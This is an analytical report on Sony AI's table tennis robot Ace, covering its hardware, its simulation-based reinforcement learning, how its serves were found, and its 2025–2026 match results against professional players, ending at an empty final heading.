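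These figures measure how soon Ace can start responding to new information. A quick response leaves more of the ball's flight for the swing, which takes much longer. The team designed the arm to complete a full swing every 0.8 seconds, after timing two players from a Japanese professional league. In match rallies, each player hit the ball every 1.01 seconds on average, but the shortest interval was 0.67 seconds. Ace can therefore keep up with the usual pace of a professional rally using full swings, but needs shorter strokes in the fastest exchanges.

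The motors receive a new target position every millisecond. Robohub reports that Ace recalculates its movement only every few tens of milliseconds, while checking that the arm will not hit the table or itself. The two rates are consistent if each calculation covers a short stretch of movement, which the motors then follow in smaller steps.

Three of the arm's joints turn in the same plane, so their speeds add up, and the center of the racket can reach 22 m/s. Two other joints turn that plane towards the ball, and the last one tilts the racket. The arm is symmetrical, so Ace has no separate forehand and backhand. The symmetry also made training easier, because the team could mirror every example and use it twice. Between rallies, the racket points away from the table, ready to swing to either side.

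### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice. Ace's policy trained on millions of virtual rallies, some against itself, according to Robohub. Practicing this much with the real robot would be too expensive and dangerous, as Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*.

The simulated shots start from situations that the team recorded in human play. This keeps the practice realistic, but may leave the policy unprepared for shots that are not in the recordings.

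During training, a second network, called a critic, estimates how much reward the policy can expect from its current situation, and the policy uses these estimates to improve. Researchers call this a privileged critic because it receives perfect information from the simulator, including the ball's exact position. The policy receives only imperfect sensor readings like those it would have in a match. It learns to combine these readings and anticipate the ball's path without anyone programming it to do so. Ace does not need the critic during a match, when perfect information is unavailable.

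Sony AI had used a similar method for GT Sophy, its AI driver for the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Dürr doubted it would work on a physical robot until he saw the results. "I didn't believe in the privileged-critic approach at the beginning," he told Sony AI.

The simulator also has to reproduce the arm's faults. At full speed, the racket trails its target position by up to 12.8 cm. Mukai and colleagues measured how each joint lags and built the lag into the simulation so the policy could learn to allow for it. They estimate that their model predicts the racket's position to within about 0.6 mm on average. However, the model relies on motor sensors, which do not detect the arm bending. Conti and colleagues estimate that bending, along with manufacturing and calibration errors, can put the racket about 8 mm from where those sensors place it.

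Training in simulation can also produce unintended habits. Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when moving back from the table would be better. Dürr said this habit "just emerged", that the team does not particularly like it, and that it may limit the variety of Ace's shots.

### Finding a serve

Ace does not use its rally policy to serve. Before each serve, a machine in the corner of the court puts a ball in the robot's cup. The arm then tosses the ball with a movement adapted from recordings of people making one-armed tosses. When Ace repeated the same toss 15 times in a test, the ball's position 0.7 seconds after leaving the cup varied by about 1 cm in every direction. Ace does not correct for this variation, so the stroke has to work despite it.

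Up to ten numbers define the stroke. They set when the racket meets the ball, the racket's speed and angle at that moment, and how long the arm takes to return to its ready position. They can also shift the point of contact slightly. A planning program turns these numbers into a smooth movement of all eight joints, or reports that the arm cannot make that movement.

A search program then tries many combinations in simulation. An illegal serve receives a smaller penalty the closer it comes to being legal, so the program can build on near misses. For example, a serve that hits the net loses 2 points, while one that clears it by too little loses only 0.3. Legal serves score higher when they have more of the qualities the team wants, such as heavy spin, high speed or a low path over the net. Finding one serve takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

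Torrente and colleagues generated 100 of these serves, of four kinds, and tried them all on the real robot without manual correction. Only 54 worked. The failures were split fairly evenly among stray tosses, calibration errors and inaccurate physics. Some balls drifted in mid-air without being touched, and the team suspects that the moving racket stirred up the air.

Expert players judge the serves that work, and the team adds the most challenging ones to the library Ace uses in matches. During a match, Ace chooses a serve with a different kind or amount of spin from the previous one, favoring those it has used least. This makes it harder for an opponent to learn any particular serve, but the rule is fixed and doesn't account for which serves the opponent is struggling with.

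### What changed after April 2025

In its June post, Sony AI listed the changes it had made to beat professionals. It made most of them by retraining the system, not redesigning it. The list covers nearly every part of the robot:

| Part of the system | April 2025 | 2026 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Search method for serves | Genetic algorithm | Bayesian optimization |
| Serves in the library | 15, all from the right | 17 to 22, from both sides |
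| Rally control | A bank of networks | One network with nine skills |
| Size of the policy | About 2 million weights | About 4.5 million weights |
| Size of the critic | About 6 million weights | About 51.5 million weights |
| Two main parts of the base | 12.4 kg | 8.3 kg |
| Time to detect the ball | About 10 ms | 8.5 ms |

(Weights are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The sizes for April 2025 are estimates from the rounded growth factors that Sony AI gives.)

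Sony AI has not published a test that isolates how much any one change contributed to Ace's results, such as matches against the same opponents with and without a larger policy. Professionals had little time for such matches, and the team changed several things between each series. Some of the changes were tested separately, in simulation or on recorded shots.

**Serves.** In April 2025, the search program simulated every serve with the same average toss, so a serve could score well in simulation but fail when the real ball rose slightly differently. From November 2025, the program tested each serve on many recorded tosses and averaged the results. Sony AI says it then had to discard far fewer serves, which left more variety for matches. Serving from both sides of the court added further variety and made it harder for players to adapt.

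Sony AI introduced the new search method in December 2025, in time for that month's matches. A genetic algorithm keeps the best serves from each round and makes random changes to them. Bayesian optimization uses all the results so far to build a statistical model of what makes a good serve, then tries serves that look promising or differ from those already tried. Sony AI wanted a more efficient search because good, legal serves are rare among the possible combinations.

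Torrente and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with a genetic algorithm in simulation, running each 200 times. Bayesian optimization reached a final reward that was 15% higher on average. It failed to find a legal serve in four runs, while the genetic algorithm failed in 11. The improvement is modest, and it does not show how many more points the serves would win.

In February 2026, the team also let the arm accelerate harder during serves, after finding that the motors had power to spare. This produced faster serves with more spin. For the March and April matches, the team removed serves that had tended to lose points and prioritized sidespin and topspin.

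**Variety in rallies.** In April 2025, Ace varied its shots by switching between separate networks. The new policy can vary them alone because it takes the desired skill as an input. Each of the nine skills combines a direction (left, middle or right) with a kind of spin (backspin, topspin or free, which presumably lets the policy choose). Ace samples these skills during a match to be less predictable. As with the serves, this is variety more than tactics, since Sony AI does not describe Ace as choosing skills to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

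**Larger networks.** Sony AI says the larger policy and critic substantially increased the reward the policy earned in training, but gives no figures. The critic probably grew much more than the policy because only the policy has to run during a match, where a slower calculation would delay Ace's response.

Ace's policy had trained on weaker shots than it would face from professionals. The team added shots to the training data from the April 2025 matches and from later internal assessments against professionals. Ace therefore had to play stronger opponents to collect the data it needed to compete with them.

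**Earlier positioning.** Those stronger shots also left Ace less time, so the team added a reward for getting into position early. The reward is larger if the arm can move freely when it hits the ball, if more time passes between the bounce and the hit, and if the base moves less during that time. The policy therefore gets the most reward by sliding to the right place before the ball bounces, then using the remaining time for the stroke. The reward might also discourage Ace from hitting too soon after the bounce, although Sony AI describes it only as a response to faster play.

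Hirano's description of the robot fits this change. She said Ace moves ahead quickly, stops and then hits, which made it hard for her to predict where the ball would go. But she had never played the earlier version, so she could not say whether this was new.

When strong opponents began hitting harder smashes, the team discovered that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast balls. Shots that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

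Conti and colleagues refitted the models using 277 games' worth of data. In the new flight model, air resistance depends on both speed and spin. The median error in the ball's predicted path fell from 9.7 mm in the April 2025 model to 8.1 mm, with larger improvements on difficult shots. The team had much less data on the fastest balls, so the model extends the trend from slower ones. Conti and colleagues argue that small errors matter less at those speeds because the ball is in the air only briefly. But Dürr still described mismatches on extreme smashes in April 2026, so the new model may not have fully solved the problem.

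The team also improved how the simulator handles bounces. A ball flexes when it hits the table hard and loses a larger share of its speed. In the new model, a ball hitting the table at a downward speed of 5 m/s rebounds at about 88% of that speed before smaller corrections, compared with 96% at 1 m/s.

The largest improvement was in the model of contact between ball and racket. The new model accounts for the racket's own rotation, which the old one ignored, and a neural network corrects the remaining errors. The model is specific to Ace's equipment, a Victas ZX-Gear Out blade with 2.1 mm Butterfly Dignics 05 rubber. The typical error in predicting the ball's speed and spin after contact fell by roughly half. Some of this drop may reflect different data, because the team had fitted the old model to an earlier set of shots.

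Conti and colleagues also report a 59% reduction in the typical error in where Ace's shots land, from 37 cm to 15 cm. The comparison is with a model that other researchers published in 2011, so it doesn't measure progress since April 2025. The remaining error still matters when Ace aims near the edge of the table. Much of it comes from balls that hit the racket away from its center, where the rubber's embossed logo and the racket's edges make the bounce harder to predict.

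Better predictions of the ball's path can help a robot return many more shots. In *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026) replayed 200 real shots by professionals to a policy trained in simulation. The same policy returned 81 of them when a physics model predicted the ball's path and 117 when a network trained on real shots did, so the extra returns came entirely from better predictions. The physics model was simpler than the one behind Ace's 2026 policy, though, and Bi and colleagues do not say that Ace used their network in its matches.

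Ace had also been short of power, so the team made it lighter and stronger. Mukai and colleagues used movements from games against elite players to calculate how close each motor came to its limit. At the most demanding moment, the motor of the arm's second joint had less than 6% of its turning force in reserve. The team replaced it with the next size up, which was predicted to raise the reserve to about 54%, and upgraded the first joint's motor as well. The prediction assumed lighter plastic gears, which the team rejected because they might not last, so the real reserve may be slightly different.

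The team took more than 4 kg off the base by redesigning two parts with software that removes unneeded material. Sony AI says the hardware changes together let Ace accelerate the second joint much faster, play more aggressively and, in particular, produce more spin. The third joint's motor still had only about 11% in reserve.

**Faster detection.** Delays also matter more against professionals, so the team cut ball detection time by about 1.5 milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 m/s travels 3 cm in that time. If nothing else changed, Ace's total delay fell from 20.2 to about 18.7 milliseconds. This was probably one of the less important changes, because Ace already reacted more than 200 milliseconds sooner than its opponents.

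## The matches from December 2025 to April 2026

Ace beat a professional in a full match for the first time in December 2025, eight months after its losses to Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. Between February and April 2026 it played eight more professionals and beat seven of them at least once. Sony AI has published every score from 2026, but none from December.

### December 2025

In its press release, Sony AI reports that Ace played four opponents in December whom it had not faced before, and beat both elite players and one of the two professionals. Sony AI does not name the players there, but on its project page it lists four people who first played Ace that month: the elite players Honoka Nozaki and Haruki Maehara, and the professionals Mayuka Taira and Kazuhiro Yoshimura. Dunham reports that Taira lost her match, so Yoshimura must have been the professional who beat Ace.

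Sony AI's written accounts don't include the score of Taira's match, so it is unclear whether Ace won easily or narrowly. They also don't include the match's length. The professionals in April 2025 apparently played best of five. If Taira did too, Ace had to win three games against her, which is somewhat stronger evidence of Ace's ability than a best-of-three win over her would be.

The match seems to have had proper officials. A photograph in Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) shows Taira posing with the research team and table tennis officials after an "official match" in December, according to the caption.

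Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* contains the only description of the play, an account of one rally. Taira hit a smash that dipped towards the corner and would normally have won the point. Ace returned it, and Peter Dürr clenched his fists and shouted "Yes!" Sony AI does not say who won the rally.

### Taira and Yoshimura

Taira comes from Shiga, in western Japan. According to Table Tennis Reference's *MAYUKA Taira*, she won the junior girls' singles at an international tournament in Thailand in May 2014, taking the final in seven games. The next month she reached her best world ranking, 226th.

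Her best-known result came at the 2019 US Open in Texas, where she reached the women's singles final and faced the top seed, Lily Zhang, who had risen to a career-high 26th in the world that year. According to Hopkins (2019), in *US Open Finals Recap*, Taira won the first game and led 10-8 in the third, but Zhang took the next four points and won the match 4-1. Taira also won the mixed doubles with Tomoya Fujimura. One of the players they beat in that final, whom Hopkins calls only Nagao, was probably Takako Nagao, Ace's first opponent of 2026.

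Taira's best ranking is a poor guide to how good she was when she played Ace. She reached it as a junior, more than 11 years before the match, and as an adult she could win a game against a player in the world's top 30.

Yoshimura has a much stronger international record. He won the singles at the 2018 Hong Kong Open and reached 34th in the men's rankings in September 2019. None of the four men Ace played in 2026 has ever ranked that high. Sony AI has not reported a rematch, so it is unknown whether the changes it made after December would have been enough to beat him.

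### The December matches without results

Ace also played previous opponents. Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka, both elite players, took part in the December tournament, and a photograph in Robohub's article shows the coach Yamato Kawamata playing the robot that month. Sony AI has not said who won any of these matches.

Leaving out returning players is reasonable if the aim is to show how Ace does against players it has not faced before. But it means that three wins from four opponents is not Ace's full record for the month. Dunham says that Takenaka has both won and lost matches against Ace, but does not say when. One of Takenaka's wins may have come in December.

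Saeki is the only player Sony AI describes as having played in both the April and December tournaments, so comparing his scores could show how much the robot had improved against the same person. Sony AI has not published his individual score from either tournament.

### The scores from 2026

The 2026 record is much more complete. In its June post, Sony AI lists the score of every game in 24 best-of-three matches, played on six dates. The table gives each match score followed by the game scores in brackets, with Ace's score first in both.

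| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | External umpires | Scores | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Takako Nagao | 195 (women) | No | 2-0 (11-4, 11-7); 2-0 (11-9, 11-8); 2-0 (11-5, 11-8) | 3 of 3 |
| 26 February | Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 2-0 (11-6, 11-4); 1-2 (11-9, 10-11, 7-11); 2-0 (11-7, 11-8); 2-1 (11-5, 9-11, 11-0) | 3 of 4 |
| 4 March | Daito Ono | 296 (men) | No | 0-2 (9-11, 7-11); 0-2 (7-11, 5-11); 0-2 (6-11, 5-11) | 0 of 3 |
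| 18 March | Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 2-0 (11-10, 11-7); 2-0 (11-3, 11-3) | 2 of 2 |
| 18 March | Shunsuke Okano | 179 (men) | No | 2-0 (11-5, 11-5); 2-0 (11-0, 11-3) | 2 of 2 |
| 25 March | Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | Yes | 2-0 (11-1, 11-3); 2-0 (11-6, 11-2); 2-1 (11-6, 6-11, 11-5) | 3 of 3 |
| 25 March | Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | Yes | 2-0 (11-3, 11-2); 0-2 (9-11, 7-11); 1-2 (11-5, 7-11, 9-11) | 1 of 3 |
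| 25 March | Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | Yes | 1-2 (11-8, 5-11, 10-11); 2-0 (11-10, 11-5) | 1 of 2 |
| 21 April | Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | Yes | 2-0 (11-6, 11-3); 2-0 (11-3, 11-7) | 2 of 2 |

Sony AI does not number the matches within a day, but it presumably lists them in the order of play. Some of the patterns described below, such as Ryuzaki's recovery, depend on this assumption.

### Nagao and Shiomi in February

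Nagao lost all six of her games. The closest was the first game of her second match, which Ace won 11-9.

Nagao and Shiomi had both left the T.League in 2025 and now play for company teams in another competition, the Japan Table Tennis League. Nagao's team belongs to the car-parts maker Denso, and Shiomi's to a bank.

Shiomi was a much more accomplished opponent than Nagao. She was runner-up in the singles at the 2016 Czech Open, reached 32nd in the women's rankings at 17 and led the under-21 rankings in December 2020. She was the first player to beat Ace in 2026. In their second match on 26 February, Ace won the first game 11-9 and reached 10-10 in the next, one point from winning the match. Shiomi won the golden point to take that game, then won the deciding game 11-7.

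Ace won the other three matches that day. In the last of them, Shiomi took the second game 11-9 but lost the decider 11-0.

Tiredness may partly explain that score. It was her tenth game of the day, and even a full best-of-seven match has only seven. Ace does not tire as a person does, so a long series of matches could favor it. But a long series also gives the human player more time to learn how the robot plays, and some of Ace's later opponents did better as the day went on.

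### Ono's three wins

Daito Ono plays for TT Saitama in the T.League. His best ranking was the lowest of the eight professionals', and he was the only one Ace never beat. On 4 March he won all three matches without losing a game.

Ace came closest to winning in the opening game, which it lost 11-9, and it never reached 10 points in any game. It scored 16 points in the first match, 12 in the second and 11 in the third. The differences are small, but they would be consistent with a player who was already better than Ace and was also learning how to play against it.

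Sony AI does not explain how Ono won. It posted video highlights of one game against each opponent. The game shown against Ono must be one that Ace lost, because Ace lost every game to him.

### Okano and Shiomi on 18 March

Two weeks later, Ace beat Shunsuke Okano as thoroughly as Ono had beaten it. Okano scored only 13 points in four games, and none in the third.

This is surprising because Okano, who plays for the same club as Ono, ranked well above him. In April 2026, Okano was 193rd in men's singles and Ono was 357th.

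Ono's style of play may have exposed a weakness in Ace that Okano's did not. Maeda, the team's head of evaluation, speaking generally rather than about Ono, told Sony AI that every player has a different style and that opponents sometimes reveal flaws the team had not seen. Okano may also have played badly.

Alternatively, the robot may have improved in the two weeks between the matches. Improvement in rallies seems less likely, because Sony AI writes that it used a single policy network for all the matches. Taken literally, this means the team did not retrain Ace after the losses to Ono. But Sony AI was contrasting the new system with the bank of networks used in April 2025, so it may have meant only that Ace used one network at a time. The team could also have changed the serves without changing the policy. A rematch with Ono would have helped settle the question, but Sony AI has not reported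 one.

Ace had a rematch with Shiomi on the same day it played Okano. She had won one of their four matches in February, but this time she lost both matches. Ace won the first game on a golden point, and she did not come close to winning another.

Shiomi is the only 2026 opponent with results from two different days, so she is the only professional who had time between matches to think about how to play Ace. The extra time did not visibly help her, but two matches are too few to conclude much about whether preparation helps.

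### Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi on 25 March

On 25 March, Ace played three professionals with outside umpires. It played eight matches and 19 games that day, far more than on any other date in 2026.

Miyuu Kihara was the highest-ranked of the three. She reached third in the under-21 rankings in 2019 and 13th in the senior rankings in 2022. In April 2026 she was 26th in women's singles and 21st in women's doubles. Sony AI calls her the highest-ranked player Ace has beaten, which is correct based on rankings from about the time of play.

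Ace won all three of its matches against Kihara. She scored four points in the first match and eight in the second. In the third she won a game 11-6 before losing the decider 11-5. Like Ono, she did better with time, but she started much further behind. Her 11-1 loss in the first game was the most one-sided opening game of any 2026 opponent.

Tonin Ryuzaki made the biggest recovery. He lost his first match, scoring only five points in two games, but won the second 11-9, 11-7. He also won the third, 5-11, 11-7, 11-9, with each side scoring 27 points.

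Sony AI's account doesn't explain what Ryuzaki changed. He may have needed one match to get used to the robot, or found something it handled badly. If they had played only the first match, the only result would have been a one-sided win for Ace over a former top-100 player. The other scores could be misleading in the same way, particularly for opponents who played only two matches.

Ryuzaki's results also depended on how Sony AI divided up the games. Ace won the first two games, lost the next two, won the fifth and lost the last two. The first five games would have given Ace a 3-2 win in a best-of-five match, while all seven would have given Ryuzaki a 4-3 win in a best-of-seven match. The players might have approached one long match differently, but the example shows how closely matched they were by the end.

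Ace's closest match of the year was against Fumiya Igarashi, who plays for Shizuoka Jade, the same T.League club as Ryuzaki. Ace won the first game 11-8 and Igarashi won the second 11-5. The decider reached 10-10, and Igarashi won the golden point.

The first game of their second match also reached 10-10. This time Ace won the golden point, and it took the next game 11-5. Over the two matches, Ace scored 48 points and Igarashi 45. Unlike Ryuzaki, Igarashi was near his highest ranking when he played the robot. He ranked 223rd in April, three months after reaching a career-best 211th.

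### Hirano on 21 April

Miu Hirano was the best-known player Ace had faced. She is the youngest woman to win the singles at the World Cup or the Asian Championships. She won team silver medals at the Tokyo and Paris Olympics and finished fifth in the singles in Paris. By April 2026 she was 31st in the women's rankings, five places below Kihara, so Hirano was Ace's strongest opponent by career-best ranking and Kihara by current ranking.

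Ace beat her twice, 11-6, 11-3 and then 11-3, 11-7. Her last game was her best, but unlike Kihara and Ryuzaki, she did not have a third match in which to improve.

Afterwards, Hirano wondered aloud whether anyone could beat the robot. Four of the seven professionals who had played it earlier that year had already beaten it, but Sony AI had not yet published any of their wins, so Hirano may not have known about them.

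### When Sony AI announced the results

Sony AI announced the December results and some of the March results on 22 April 2026, together with the Nature study. It published the rest of the March results on 10 June.

| Matches | 22 April 2026 | 10 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, four new opponents | Wins and losses, no scores | Nothing new |
| December 2025, returning players | No results | No results |
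| 17 February to 18 March 2026 | Not mentioned | All scores |
| 25 March 2026 | Each opponent lost at least once | All scores |
| 21 April 2026 | Not mentioned | All scores |

Sony AI's April press release gave the misleading impression that Ace had beaten every professional it played in March. Sony AI wrote that Ace had played three new professionals that month and defeated all three at least once, which fits Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi. But Ace had played two others that month, Ono and Okano, and Ono had won every game.

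Sony AI may have left those matches out because they were internal assessments. That would be a sensible rule, and it also excluded good results, such as the wins over Nagao and Okano, but the release should have explained it. The phrase "at least once" also obscured Ace's losses, since Ryuzaki had won two of his three matches and Igarashi one of his two.

Hirano's match probably came too late for the release, since she played only the day before.

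In April news reports, O'Brien wrote that Ace had beaten three of four "high-skill players" in December, without distinguishing the professionals from the elite players, and Dunham wrote that Ace had beaten professionals in December and March. Neither named the March opponents or gave any scores. The press release referred readers to the project page for further details of the December and March matches, but the page does not give the scores or name any March opponents.

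The June post corrected most of this. Sony AI included the internal assessments, marked them as such, and gave Ace's win rate against Ono as 0% in the table. The text is less direct. It opens with wins over seven ranked professionals and later says that Ace won a match against "all but one opponent", without naming Ono. In a shorter round-up of its work that month, Sony AI (2026) repeated the wins over seven professionals and left out the losses. The round-up also begins by saying that June brought a new milestone, which could make readers think the matches took place in June, when Sony AI published the results.

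### When Ace met its goal

Sony AI's goal was for Ace to beat a world-ranked professional. Ace did so before the Nature study came out, but the date depends on what counts as ranked.

Ace had already beaten a ranked professional in December, when it defeated Taira, if an old ranking counts. Sony AI seems to have wanted a stricter standard, because it writes that after December it still needed to find out whether Ace could consistently beat "ranked professionals". It describes its 2026 opponents as having current or recent rankings, but "recent" is a loose description for some of them. Nagao's ranking peaked in April 2017 and Ryuzaki's in September 2017, and Sony AI does not say when either player dropped off the list.

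On 18 March, Okano became the first currently ranked opponent of 2026 to lose to Ace, but their match had no outside umpires. Ace's first wins that clearly involved both a currently ranked opponent and outside umpires came against Kihara and Igarashi on 25 March, four weeks before the study appeared.

### After April 2026

Sony AI has not reported any matches after Hirano's. In October 2026, the player list on its project page had no later opponents, but it also omitted all the professionals from February to April, so Ace could have played more matches that are not listed.

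## How points were won and lost

In April 2025, Ace's opponents could hit the ball harder than it could, but good serves and varied spin helped the robot win most of its games against the elite players.

| April 2025 | Ace | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Points won directly on serve, elite matches only | 16 | 8 |
| Fastest shot | 16.4 m/s | At least 19.6 m/s |
| Winning shots compared with average shots | About the same | Stronger |
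| Usual way of scoring | Several kinds of shot | Fast topspin |

The serve points come from Sony AI's press release, the speeds from Science Japan, and the last two rows from SlashGear's summary of the study. Sony AI's June post compares speed and spin for the 2026 matches but doesn't include their serve points or return rates.

Players' comments help to explain these figures, but Sony supplied most of the comments. Dunham notes that Sony AI provided those from Mayuka Taira and Rui Takenaka. Miu Hirano answered Sony AI's own questions for its June post, and Kinjiro Nakamura's remark appears in the study, which Sony's researchers wrote. The comments are still useful, and Takenaka explains how to beat the robot. But the June post quotes only Hirano, who lost both her matches. Daito Ono, who beat Ace all three times they played, would have been a better person to ask about its weaknesses.

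### Points from the serve

A serve wins the point directly when the receiver cannot return it onto the table. Against the elite players, Ace won slightly more than one point per game this way, while the players won slightly more than one point every two games.

Ace scored 77 points in the seven games it won and at most about 60 in the six it lost, so more than a tenth of its points came straight from the serve. It won only one more game than the elite players did, and three of the five matches went to a deciding game, so eight extra points could easily have changed who won a match.

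The difference could partly be luck. If each of the 24 direct serve points had been equally likely to go to either side, Ace would still have won at least 16 of them about 8% of the time.

Ace's serves were probably also harder to return because players weren't used to them. A receiver normally judges spin partly from the server's arm and racket, and few players have practiced against a robot arm that tosses the ball from a cup. At least three of the five elite players had never faced Ace. Players who met it regularly might learn to read its serves, which is presumably one reason the team later added serves from the other side of the court.

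The elite players had trained for years to deceive receivers with spin, but they won only eight points outright on serve. This fits Peter Dürr's description of Ace's ability to read spin as superhuman. Ace measures the spin that a human receiver has to guess.

### Returning spin

Sony AI reports that Ace consistently returned over 75% of balls at spin rates up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second. It says this far exceeds the figures reported for earlier robots in competitive play. Google DeepMind's robot returned only about half of the balls that had moderate backspin.

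A strong player can miss up to a quarter of the balls, because every rally ends when somebody fails to make a good return. If two equal players each returned 75% of the balls they faced, the average rally would have four good shots, including the serve. Ace's rate also includes balls that its opponents hit as hard as they could to win the point. The figure shows that Ace could handle spin, but without a rate for the human players in the same matches, it doesn't show that Ace handled spin better than they did.

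The figure also stops at less than half of the sport's maximum spin of about 160 turns a second. Sony AI says on its project page that Ace can measure more than 9,000 turns a minute, or 150 a second, so measuring spin should not be the main obstacle above 450 rad/s (about 72 turns a second). But Ace's readings become less accurate at high spin rates, and a small error in the racket's angle matters more when the ball is spinning fast. The professionals of 2026 produced substantially more spin than the April players, so a return rate for their highest-spin shots would be particularly useful.

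When Takenaka served with complex spin, Ace returned the ball with complex spin, which made it difficult to deal with. Takenaka then tried a knuckle serve, which has little or no spin, and Ace returned a simpler ball. This let Takenaka attack on the third shot of the rally, the server's next shot after the serve. Takenaka thought this was the key reason for winning.

The physics makes this plausible. Depending on how the racket meets the ball, a player can use some of the incoming spin to put spin on the return. When the ball arrives without spin, all the spin on the return has to come from the movement of the racket. The version of Ace in the study was better at reading spin than at producing it, so a knuckle serve would have forced it to rely on its weaker skill.

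Ace usually got the ball back, but its return could be easy to attack. Such a return counts as a success in a return rate, even if the robot loses the point on the next shot. Players found almost the opposite weakness in DeepMind's robot, which could hardly return heavy backspin at all.

Takenaka has also lost to Ace, and Dunham does not say when the win took place. The team may have since reduced the problem by giving the arm stronger motors and retraining the policy, but Sony AI has not said whether knuckle serves still work against Ace.

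### Winning without extra speed

SlashGear reports that in April 2025 the human players scored mostly with fast topspin, and that their winning shots tended to be stronger than their average shots. It says Ace scored with several techniques, and that its winning shots were much like its other shots. Nature Asia says Ace won points with diverse types of spin rather than simply faster shots, and Kyodo News also mentions the variety of spin.

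A human player who wants to end a rally naturally chooses topspin, because it pulls a fast ball down onto the table. The player waits for an easy ball to attack, then hits it much harder than usual. Ace does not seem to have varied its pace in this way.

An opponent can lose a point to an ordinary shot by misreading its spin, moving the wrong way or making a mistake. The comparison of shot speeds does not distinguish these causes. Ace may have won some points by keeping the ball in play until the other player missed, though ScienceAlert credits its "masterful control".

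Hirano's account supports the idea that consistency mattered, at least by 2026. She told Sony AI that in a steady rally the robot "doesn't make any mistakes at all". It coped with both her spin and her hard shots. Ace was evidently hard to outlast, though she did score 19 points in four games.

She also thought that even top players could use Ace for practice. She said earlier table tennis machines had been on such a different level from people that she had never seen adult players use one. This fits her view of Ace as an opponent, because a good practice partner keeps returning the ball.

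The April finding also supports part of Michael Spranger's defense of the robot. In an Associated Press story carried by The Durango Herald, he said that Ace had to win "by actually playing the game", not just by hitting the ball faster than any human could. Ace was not winning on speed in April 2025, when its fastest shot was 16.4 m/s, about 16% slower than the fastest shot it returned, at 19.6 m/s. Without air resistance, a ball would travel the length of the table in 0.17 seconds at the slower speed and 0.14 seconds at the faster one.

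These are the speeds of single shots, so they do not show how hard either side usually hit. Ace returned one shot at 19.6 m/s, but it may not have been able to return most shots at that speed.

### Speed and spin in 2026

By 2026, Ace was hitting the ball faster and with more spin than in April 2025. According to Sony AI's June post, its shots were about as fast as its professional opponents', but it could not match their highest spin.

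Peter Stone said in April that Ace was now hitting the ball as hard and with as much spin as people do. The June comparison supports his claim about speed, but his claim about spin was right only if he meant typical shots or players below the professionals' level.

Sony AI suggests that producing more spin could help Ace beat better opponents, if heavy spin is a mark of stronger players. That seems likely, since the professionals of 2026 differed from the players of April 2025 much more in spin than in speed. But Ace had already beaten several professionals who could produce more spin, so better positioning, consistency and quick reactions can evidently make up for some of the difference.

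In the December and March matches, Ace also played faster rallies and hit more aggressive shots, aimed closer to the edges of the table, than before, according to Sony AI's press release. A shot near the edge makes the opponent move further but is also more likely to miss. The release does not give Ace's error rate, so it is not clear how many extra points Ace won or lost this way.

### Balls off the net and other surprises

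During a rally, a ball that clips the net and lands on the other side is still in play. The contact can change the ball's speed, direction and spin after the other player has started to respond. People usually consider it bad luck to lose a point this way.

Ace is well suited to returning balls that clip the net. At 10 m/s, a ball takes about 0.14 seconds to travel from the net to the end of the table, less than the roughly 0.23 seconds an elite player needs to react. Players may have slightly longer because clipping the net often slows the ball and they usually stand behind the table. Ace can start correcting its stroke after about 0.02 seconds.

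In a study video included in Walia's article, Ace abruptly changes its movement after the ball hits the net. Sony AI sees this as evidence that the robot can handle situations that are rare and difficult to simulate. That is reasonable, because the policy keeps receiving new measurements and does not need information about why the ball changed course. But Sony AI's press release does not give the number of net balls Ace faced or the share it returned, so a few good examples could make it look more reliable than it was.

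Ace also played shots that surprised people. Nakamura, the former Olympian, had thought one of them was impossible until he watched the robot play it. Dürr told Dunham that Ace reacts differently from people and "creates surprising situations" because it trains itself in simulation instead of learning from watching people play. Its simulated rallies start with recorded human shots, but it learns to return them without copying human responses.

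An unusual shot is useful because opponents have not practiced against it. It may become less useful once they have seen it a few times, and Nakamura's remark suggests that people might learn to play it themselves.

### Playing an opponent without emotions

Taira and Hirano both found Ace hard to read because it showed no emotion. Hirano missed being able to read her opponent, which she uses against a person to think several shots ahead. If she serves to one place, she expects the opponent to wait there for the next serve, so she can follow with a long serve and anticipate the reaction. When she is ahead and her opponent is discouraged, she attacks more to break their spirit. When she is behind, she plays her usual game, because an opponent who is desperate to win may get flustered and make mistakes.

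None of this worked against the robot. Hirano had no idea what it was thinking, and when it made a mistake, "it just resets".

Her account fits how Ace works. Ace varies its rally shots by sampling from its skills, so a player who looks for the intention behind a shot may find none. The score does not affect its choice of serve. Ace therefore cannot get nervous at 10-10 or detect that its opponent is nervous.

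Ace usually arrives early and stops before it hits, which Hirano sees as a quality of strong players. According to Hirano, the better players are, the less busy they look, and few strong players hit while moving. A player who has already stopped can still choose among several shots, while one who has to hit on the run gives the opponent some idea of which shots are possible.

Taira and Hirano described being surprised more than being overpowered. This agrees with the April 2025 measurements, in which Ace scored in varied ways without hitting its winning shots any harder. But both players had little experience with the robot, while Takenaka, who had faced it before the December tournament, could describe a clear pattern in its returns.

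### Power and stronger serves

Hirano thought that an opponent with a better serve or more power, especially a man, could break through Ace's defense. Ace's 2026 results support this, though not conclusively. It won 13 of its 14 matches against women but only four of its ten against men. However, it played only four men, and one of them, Shunsuke Okano, lost as heavily as any opponent.

The results also do not show whether the men won through power, serves or something else. The April serve figures cover only elite players, whose serves seldom won a point directly. A professional's serve could still be very effective without winning the point directly, by drawing a weak return as Takenaka's did.

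Hard shots might beat Ace even though it reacts so quickly, because its arm still has to cover the distance and meet the ball at the right angle. A very hard shot to a distant corner could win the point even if the robot had correctly predicted where the ball would go. Walia attributes the April defeats to the professionals exploiting Ace's limited reach and speed, which is close to Hirano's view.

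### What the engineers would like to fix

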